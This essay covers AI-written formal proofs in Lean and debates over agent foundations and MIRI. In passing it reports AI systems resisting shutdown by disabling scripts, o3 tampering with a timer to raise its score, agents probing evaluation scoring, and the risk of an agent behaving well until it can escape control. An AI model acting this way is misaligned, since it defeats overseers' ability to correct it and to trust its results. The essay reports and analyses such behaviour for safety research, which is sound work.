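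Productive mistakes are less useful to someone who has to decide whether to switch on a machine. A mistaken proof that a robot never hits anyone might inspire excellent research, but the robot could still hit someone. The claim that correctness isn't sufficient applies much better to safety, since a correct proof about the wrong property wouldn't protect anyone either.

### Eleven days for Fermat

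Formal proofs used to take so much work that most of these questions didn't arise. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, began leading a project to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, with a five-year grant of £1 million. In August 2026 dozens of AI agents wrote such a proof in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,000 intermediate theorems, with only occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project, in which agents directed by the company's staff took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof took about 100 mathematicians and 15,000 pages, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines.

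The Fermat project only slightly increased mathematicians' confidence in the theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard had already put the chance that the human proof was correct at 99.9 per cent, and he said the new version "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The classification project found more problems. Most were minor, such as errors in tables, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy ones. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that a flaw in one published argument made them take a different route. Specialists had been right to trust the classification, but decades of reading and discussion had left errors in its published proof. This suggests that the social process DeMillo and Lipton defend is better at producing understanding than at catching every mistake.

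Checking proofs in Lean would probably have caught some of the errors in AI safety theory, such as those in the original theorems about prover-estimator debate and unhackable rewards. But most disputes about the field's theorems are about whether the premises are true of real systems, which checking a proof in Lean can't resolve.

A proof can be wrong even when Lean appears to have checked it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof, a few lines long, that Lean appeared to accept. The proof exploited a bug in a function that extracts part of a string of text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty string, while the compiled program gave back the whole text. Together, the two results imply that an empty string isn't empty, and any statement can be proved from that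 contradiction.

Lean's developers fixed the bug within days, and careful readers could have spotted the trick without knowing about the bug. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the bogus proof needed an extra one for trusting compiled code. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* tells people to check for extra axioms and to make sure that the code compiles and that the compiled files include the main theorem. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. To look for cheating, Buzzard also had an AI agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and then inspected the hundred or so lines it found.

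In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems checked in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't convinced himself by studying them. Anyone with a large enough computer can at least test that authority by running the check again. For the Fermat proof, Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

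### Checking the statement

When a computer checks the steps of a proof, people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, sees this division of work as a way for people to oversee AI whose reasoning is too long to read. Miranda warns that a correct proof of the wrong claim is worse than no proof, but thinks that checking a statement takes far less effort than checking a proof.

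Checking that a formal statement matches the intended claim can be harder than it looks. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog, Buzzard gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it, but someone could easily prove a theorem that assumes it, and that theorem would be worthless.

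Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic could compare its version of the statement with one that mathematicians had already written. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. As of November 2026, Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 groups that fit into none of the infinite families. The formal statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's main library.

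Of the 722 papers that OpenAI released, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did.

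Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definitions had left out one of the sporadic groups, the statement would have been false, and no proof should have passed. This is good evidence against omissions, but not against extra entries in the list.

A successful proof gives limited reassurance about a safety theorem, because many mistakes in the statement would make it easier to prove. Defining "harm" too narrowly, for example, makes it easier to prove that a system does no harm. The warehouse robot's proof succeeded partly because the specification ignored falling boxes. If developers rewarded an AI for finding proofs and let it choose the definitions, it would also have a reason to choose narrow ones.

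When an AI can write proofs quickly, researchers can use them to test definitions. Before using a formal definition of "resists shutdown", for example, a researcher could ask an AI to prove that the definition covers a model that disables its shutdown script and excludes a robot that charges its battery. The researcher could also ask for the most surprising consequence the AI can derive. An AI asked to refute the Fermat statement would soon try zeros and expose the mistake. These tests catch only errors that somebody thinks to look for or recognises on seeing them, but they used to take an expert weeks.

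The method could even help with an argument like Landry's. An AI could try to translate his notation into Lean and, wherever a step didn't follow, list the extra assumptions needed. His critics would then only have to read the definitions and assumptions instead of hundreds of pages. They would still have to decide whether the assumptions are true of real machines and whether the translation matches what Landry meant.

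### Choosing what to prove

For some mathematicians, finding the right definitions was always the hard part. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) describes a theorem that was "shockingly easy to prove" once its author had found a framework for stating it. One of the definitions in that framework later became the key to solving a well-known problem in Bessis's field. But Bessis complains that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and gives little credit for definitions.

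Formalising questions about AI may be harder still. In a forum discussion of what AI mathematicians could do for safety, one commenter knew of basically no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with advanced AI, and thought that turning a real problem into one is usually most of the work. Another participant was more hopeful about subjects that are already partly mathematical, such as how to break a neural network down into understandable circuits, and argued that researchers can now try many more definitions because it takes so little effort to see what follows from them.

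People may also end up with a proof they can't learn from. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, now has a proof in 17 million lines of AI-assisted code. Madhavapeddy (2026) notes in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that the proof is certified correct, although no human yet understands how it works. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof must be something people can share and understand. Mathematicians can use the word "proof" that way, but they now know that the hypothesis is true.

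Not understanding the proof of a safety theorem is a practical problem, because real systems rarely meet a theorem's preconditions exactly and users need to know what happens when a precondition almost holds. In the shutdown example, a reader can see where the proof assumes that blocking the switch carries no penalty, and can work out that the conclusion reverses if f falls below 0.81. Nobody can learn such things by reading a proof of 17 million lines. An AI could instead weaken each assumption in turn and check whether it can still find a proof, which would tell users much of what they need to know without anyone reading the original. Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace explanations for people, though it expects that mathematicians may have no other way to keep up with AI's output.

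## Is there an exact theory of agency to be found, and does finding it need experiments?

AI can now prove theorems much faster than people, but a theorem about agents is useful only if it is stated in the right concepts. Some researchers expect those concepts to be as exact as the ones in physics. Others think agency is too messy to have exact laws, in which case faster proofs won't bring theorists much closer to understanding real AI systems.

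### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo named the first view "realism about rationality" and explained why it seemed doubtful. Ngo compared intelligence with momentum and with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity. If a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a stationary 1-kilogram ball and sticks to it, the pair must move off at 2 metres per second, whatever the balls are made of. Fitness is roughly how well equipped an organism is to leave descendants. Biology depends on the concept, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness. It depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings, so thick fur that helps an animal in snow would be a burden in a desert.

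People who think intelligence is like momentum tend to expect that there is one ideal way to make decisions and that very capable AI will be an agent. They also tend to see contradictory preferences as a serious defect, even in an agent that never loses anything because of them. Ngo doubted that intelligence is like momentum, mainly because it looks messy in humans, animals and neural networks. Human intelligence works in situations that evolution never prepared it for, but that doesn't mean it is easy to formalise. Animals can also thrive in new environments, and their fitness is still hard to formalise.

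Ngo accepted that we predict each other's everyday behaviour quite well by assuming that people have consistent beliefs and goals. It is less clear whether that assumption would still work for a much more capable mind. Relying on it there might be like using Newton's laws instead of relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their sense of how things move to reason about outer space.

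Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, replied that the case for agent foundations hardly depends on who is right. Demski thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but biologists still study fitness and use it in the theory of evolution to explain a great deal. In Demski's view, researchers who see similarities between many kinds of minds should want a theory that explains those similarities, even if it isn't as exact as physics, just as biologists should have wanted the theory of evolution.

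In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as one about ideal cases. Fitness is a sensible concept for real organisms, but "perfect fitness" probably isn't, because it is hard to say what a perfectly fit organism would be like or what biologists would learn from it. Ngo suspected the same of perfect rationality. Demski answered that the field had inherited this ideal from decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π can reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 10 per cent, although only one is mathematically possible. Logical induction, a method published in 2016, describes how such probabilities should improve as the agent does more calculation, but it still needs massive computing power. Ngo replied that starting from an ideal won't help researchers much if the ideal is incoherent.

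Another participant pointed to cryptography, which might have looked hopelessly messy in the 1960s. Cryptographers can now prove that many different protocols are secure as long as a few well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. Theory helps in cryptography because testing alone would miss rare failures. However, cryptographers design their protocols so that they can prove things about them, and developers don't design trained networks that way.

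### What the theory is supposed to do

Much of this argument was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that did most to promote agent foundations. It called its programme "highly reliable agent design". The aim was to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete and principled way, including how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, or about another agent with far more computing power. People disagreed for years about whether this work was valuable, partly because they had different ideas of what it was for. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, separated three possible purposes:

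| Purpose | What success would look like | Why critics reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Less confusion | Researchers understand reasoning well enough to notice and fix mistakes in AI systems, with or without an exact theory | Inexact theories can't help with real systems, or other research would reduce confusion faster |
| A theory to build from | Somebody can use it to design at least one capable agent that people have good reason to trust | No theory that exact exists, or applying it would be too costly |
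| A theory that predicts any agent | It gives a rough prediction of what any agent will do, including an opaque trained network | No theory is both that exact and that general |

Unlike a theory of the last kind, which has to cover every design, a theory to build from needs to cover only one. An engineer can know how to build a sound bridge without being able to tell whether any given heap of stones piled across a river will stand. But if developers keep training networks as they do now, a theory to build from will help only indirectly, by improving general understanding.

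Rice thought that MIRI's researchers mostly wanted less confusion or a theory to build from. John Wentworth, who is looking for the "true names" of concepts such as agency, wants a theory that makes predictions. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes his comparison with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains properties such as the pressure of a gas. Physicists could in principle calculate the pressure from the laws that govern each particle, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

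Rice and Manheim also describe a more modest case for the work, which is that it has some use even if other research is more important. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory can help explain how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI system unsafe. But Dai has also warned that such research could speed up the development of capable AI more than it helps with safety, and gave this as a reason for no longer working on decision theory.

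In 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, expected the techniques that people could use in a safe AI to have "very simple cores", each of which would fit into about three paragraphs. Yudkowsky's example was causal models. Working out everything that follows from them takes many difficult proofs, but the basic idea is simple. You draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and when you set a variable yourself, you erase the arrows that lead into it. Yudkowsky wrote that the "complicated aspects will not carry over to real AIs later", an argument that changes how one should judge MIRI's theorems.

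If so, a theorem can be useful even when a real system violates its preconditions, because proving it may help people find a simple idea that does apply. The distinction between a reward that adjusts a network and a reward that the network pursues as a goal might be such an idea. It takes a paragraph to explain and is relevant to any network trained with rewards. But this defence is hard to test, because whenever a theorem fails to describe a real system, its supporters can say that the useful idea is still to come.

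### How far an inexact theory can reach

Rohin Shah doubted that MIRI's theories would ever be exact enough to matter. He argued that people can build complicated things in many layers only if each layer is extremely reliable. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore how the computer stores numbers, because the sum is basically always right. Other programmers can then build on that code, and others on theirs, until they have something as complicated as a search engine. If each of ten layers fails independently in 5 per cent of cases, the whole system works only about 60 per cent of the time. If each fails once in a billion times, the system fails about once in 100 million.

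Inexact theories are still useful for questions close to their subject. Biologists can infer from natural selection that overusing antibiotics will favour resistant bacteria, a conclusion only one step from the theory. Shah thought that a theory of rationality would be at least two steps from an advanced AI system, because researchers would first have to apply it to machine learning and then use machine learning to build the system. Shah was more hopeful about inexact ideas that apply directly to machine learning.

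Demski pointed out that biologists have built on the concept of fitness too, for example in the theory of why animals help their relatives. Demski also thought safety requires only an argument with a few assumptions, each very likely. Computer security experts don't usually need an exact model of an attacker, just as the warehouse robot's proof needed people's top speed but no theory of where they were going. Shah replied that the assumptions must be about the system somebody actually builds, and that an inexact theory makes it hard to be confident in them.

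In a comment on Rice's article, Rice's co-author David Manheim disagreed that exact theories survive more levels because they lose nothing on the way. He argued that every move to a higher level loses accuracy, even in physics. Newton's laws are less accurate than quantum theory, but physicists can use them safely because they know how large the error is. The model of perfectly rational agents is wrong too, but economists can at least begin to estimate by how much. Behavioural economics is based on more realistic psychology, but Manheim thinks it is harder to build on because nobody can measure its errors in the same way.

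Suppose engineers know that each level adds at most 1 per cent to the error. After ten levels the error is at most about 10.5 per cent, so they can leave a margin. If each level usually adds 1 per cent but has no known limit, they can't tell what margin would be enough.

Manheim's test is more useful than asking whether agency is "really" exact, because we can apply it to each theorem separately. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models partly passes because it includes an error formula, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lacks.

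### A sceptical funder and MIRI's change of course

The most detailed outside assessment came in 2017 from Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder. Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that developers who didn't understand their systems might cause a catastrophe. But he thought there was only about a 20 per cent chance that mature work on highly reliable agent design would significantly help people build aligned AI, even if there were little other alignment research. He lowered this to around 10 per cent when he allowed for other research, mainly because he saw more promise in training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

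Dewey's main reason was that nobody seemed to have used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had said that AIXI inspired their work, but Dewey considered this much weaker support. Few AI researchers were enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had asked seven professors and a graduate student to review five of MIRI's papers, and their reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research. Still, Dewey respected the judgement of MIRI's researchers and thought that philosophers had neglected their good work on decision theory, so a lack of outside support wasn't conclusive. The percentages are personal estimates, and Dewey expected parts of the assessment to be mistaken.

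MIRI focused on agent foundations from 2013, then turned to more engineering-heavy research in 2017. In late 2020 its then leader, Nate Soares, wrote that this push had "largely failed". MIRI (2024) later announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the organisation had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop developing frontier AI for a very long time.

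MIRI's agent foundations team left the organization at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as an independent group. Demski, who lost a job as a result, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By October 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and running a channel for AI news and analysis.

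MIRI said it stopped supporting this research for lack of time, though critics could take the decision as an admission that they were right. In a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away, and an exact theory could exist but take thirty years to find. One reader asked why MIRI would stop supporting the research that a halt to AI development would give people time to do. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped that people would use the time to enhance human intelligence first, and leave alignment to the smarter people this produced. One member of MIRI's staff disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators write safety standards.

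### Ngo changes position

Ngo became more interested in this research while MIRI was giving it up. In the discussion of *Agent foundations*, Ngo reported now endorsing something very close to realism about rationality. Ngo had associated the field with agents that have infinite computing power, but came to see more promise in using it to study how agents interact. Ngo's theory treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, and is meant to apply equally to the parts of a mind, companies and countries.

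The theory departs from expected utility because of cases like this one. Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and they have to merge into one agent that will divide ten cakes. Suppose the new agent maximises a weighted average of their utilities. If Alice's weight is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4, giving Alice everything scores 6 and an even split scores 5, so Bob gets nothing. If the weights are equal, every division scores 5, and a tiny incentive could lead the agent to give everything to either of them. Alice and Bob might want the agent to value fairness, but neither of their utility functions includes it.

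Critics replied that the problem largely disappears if each extra cake matters less than the last. For example, if the value of a person's cakes is the square root of how many they have, giving two people five each produces a total value of about 4.5, while giving all ten to one person produces only about 3.2. Another critic thought that a simple theory covering every scale would miss important things, such as how millions of people cooperate to run a country with a space programme. So even people who expect to find an exact theory of agency disagree about whether utility functions should be at its centre.

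### Can theorists do without experiments?

The danger of experimenting on powerful agents is only part of Alex Altair's argument in *Agent foundations*. Altair also finds it hard to think of any experiment that would help with the present work, and compares being asked for one to being asked for a soldered prototype. In Altair's view, researchers already have enough facts about agents from decades of living among other people, and now have to understand what those facts imply. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time, a century before Turing, could have worked out the theory of computation without first inventing the transistor, if they had believed that the world depended on it.

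The longest reply argued that researchers find out through experiments whether their mathematics describes anything real. Humans are generally intelligent and behave like agents in some ways, and anyone can test a language model cheaply. If a theory doesn't apply to either, it is hard to see why we should trust it about the first dangerous AI. The critic also thought that researchers lacked some of the facts, above all how far the systems people want to align can be described as agents. This seems right. For example, we have to study o3 itself to learn whether it tampered with a timer to get a higher score or out of habit, because we can't deduce that from a theorem about agents in general.

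The same critic warned that success stories like Turing's are a biased sample. People remember the mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, most of which will never be useful. Computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. A defender of theory answered that most experiments produce nothing useful either, and that thought experiments have contributed a great deal to science, including relativity. The critic replied that scientists then used experiments to decide which of those ideas to keep.

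The precedents Altair cites support the critic more than they support Altair. Altair mentions that cosmologists can't intervene in the early universe and that physicists got the first nuclear reactions mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists have observations from telescopes, and the physicists had measured how uranium behaves when neutrons hit it. Turing did work without experiments, but he was defining what a clerk can do with pencil and paper, and anyone could check his description against a real clerk.

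Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory, which is hard to test because it mostly concerns energies far beyond physicists' reach. Altair called this a misconception and said the goal was a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Altair constantly worried about whether assumptions matched reality, but after more than three years had no theory ready to test and expected that one might take a few more. Both sides therefore agree that a finished theory must be tested, but disagree about whether testing should start earlier and help researchers choose their concepts.

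The Solomonoff prior, which AIXI uses, favours patterns that short programs can produce. One participant had already predicted that language models would be reasonably good at extrapolating such patterns from examples in their prompt, with no further training, and reported that they apparently were. This is a real but modest test, because it concerns prediction rather than goals, and any system that is good at finding patterns might pass it. The participant also described the evidence as very loose.

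### What the agents of 2026 change

Altair's case against experimenting on existing models relied on the claim that they don't display the phenomenon that agent foundations studies. That was debatable in 2025 and is harder to defend now. Models have disabled shutdown scripts to finish a task, and agents involved in a security incident in July 2026 seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation scored them. Theories of instrumental convergence are about this kind of behaviour, in which an agent does something as a means to another end. But the behaviour is still weaker and less consistent than those theories describe. In one set of tests, a single clear instruction was enough to stop the models from resisting shutdown.

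How much researchers can learn about powerful agents from weak ones depends on how behaviour changes with capability. If a tendency grows smoothly from one model to the next, they can measure it in several models and extrapolate. But an agent might also behave well only until it is capable enough to escape control. Measurements of weaker agents would not reveal that change, just as no number of measurements on rougher ice reveals how the puck moves on frictionless ice. Altair's premise is still persuasive for sudden changes of this kind.

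For gradual changes, experiments could test the theory directly. Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney found that agents with randomly chosen goals would tend to prefer actions that leave more choices for later. Researchers could give AI agents a range of unfamiliar tasks and vary how many later choices one action leaves open, while keeping its cost and the instructions the same. If agents took that action more often as the number of choices grew, and more capable agents did so more consistently, the theory would have predicted something about real systems. If they didn't, that would suggest that trained agents' goals aren't random in the way the theorems assume.

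Such tests have also become easier to run. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum discussion from 2026, one researcher reported that AI was good at writing simple empirical tests and finding known results. For novel theory it was "almost always useless", because its words sounded relevant but made no sense together. When somebody asked about newer models, the reply was that it was still unclear. AI can now write long proofs quickly, but finding the right definition of agency is a different kind of task. If AI can also find that definition, MIRI's main reason for abandoning the subject becomes weaker, because work that would have taken decades might take months.

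### Results that would change people's minds

The result most likely to change a sceptic's mind is the one Dewey identified, in which someone uses a complete theoretical description of an AI system to predict or fix a problem in a real one. A surprising prediction would be especially good evidence, since people can often explain a familiar failure in the language of agents after it has happened. Dewey would also have become more optimistic about MIRI's work if serious problems had appeared in training AI to reason as people do. Shah would have updated significantly on a theory of rationality exact enough to build on, but would still not have considered MIRI's research a better use of additional effort.

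Demski's position depends on the belief that nobody can be highly confident that an advanced AI is aligned without understanding such systems much better. It doesn't depend on how exact the theory turns out to be. Demski's case would be much weaker if developers managed to justify high confidence, using only tests and better training, in systems capable enough to deceive their testers. Success with less capable systems wouldn't settle the question.

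Altair's view of experiments would be harder to defend if measurements led theorists to a concept they hadn't thought of. This has happened in biology. In the 1930s Max Kleiber found that an animal's energy use rises roughly with its body mass to the power of 3/4, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about 8 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and others explained this law decades later by deriving it from the way branching networks, such as blood vessels, supply a body. Bodies are as messy as minds, but their energy use still follows a fairly exact law.
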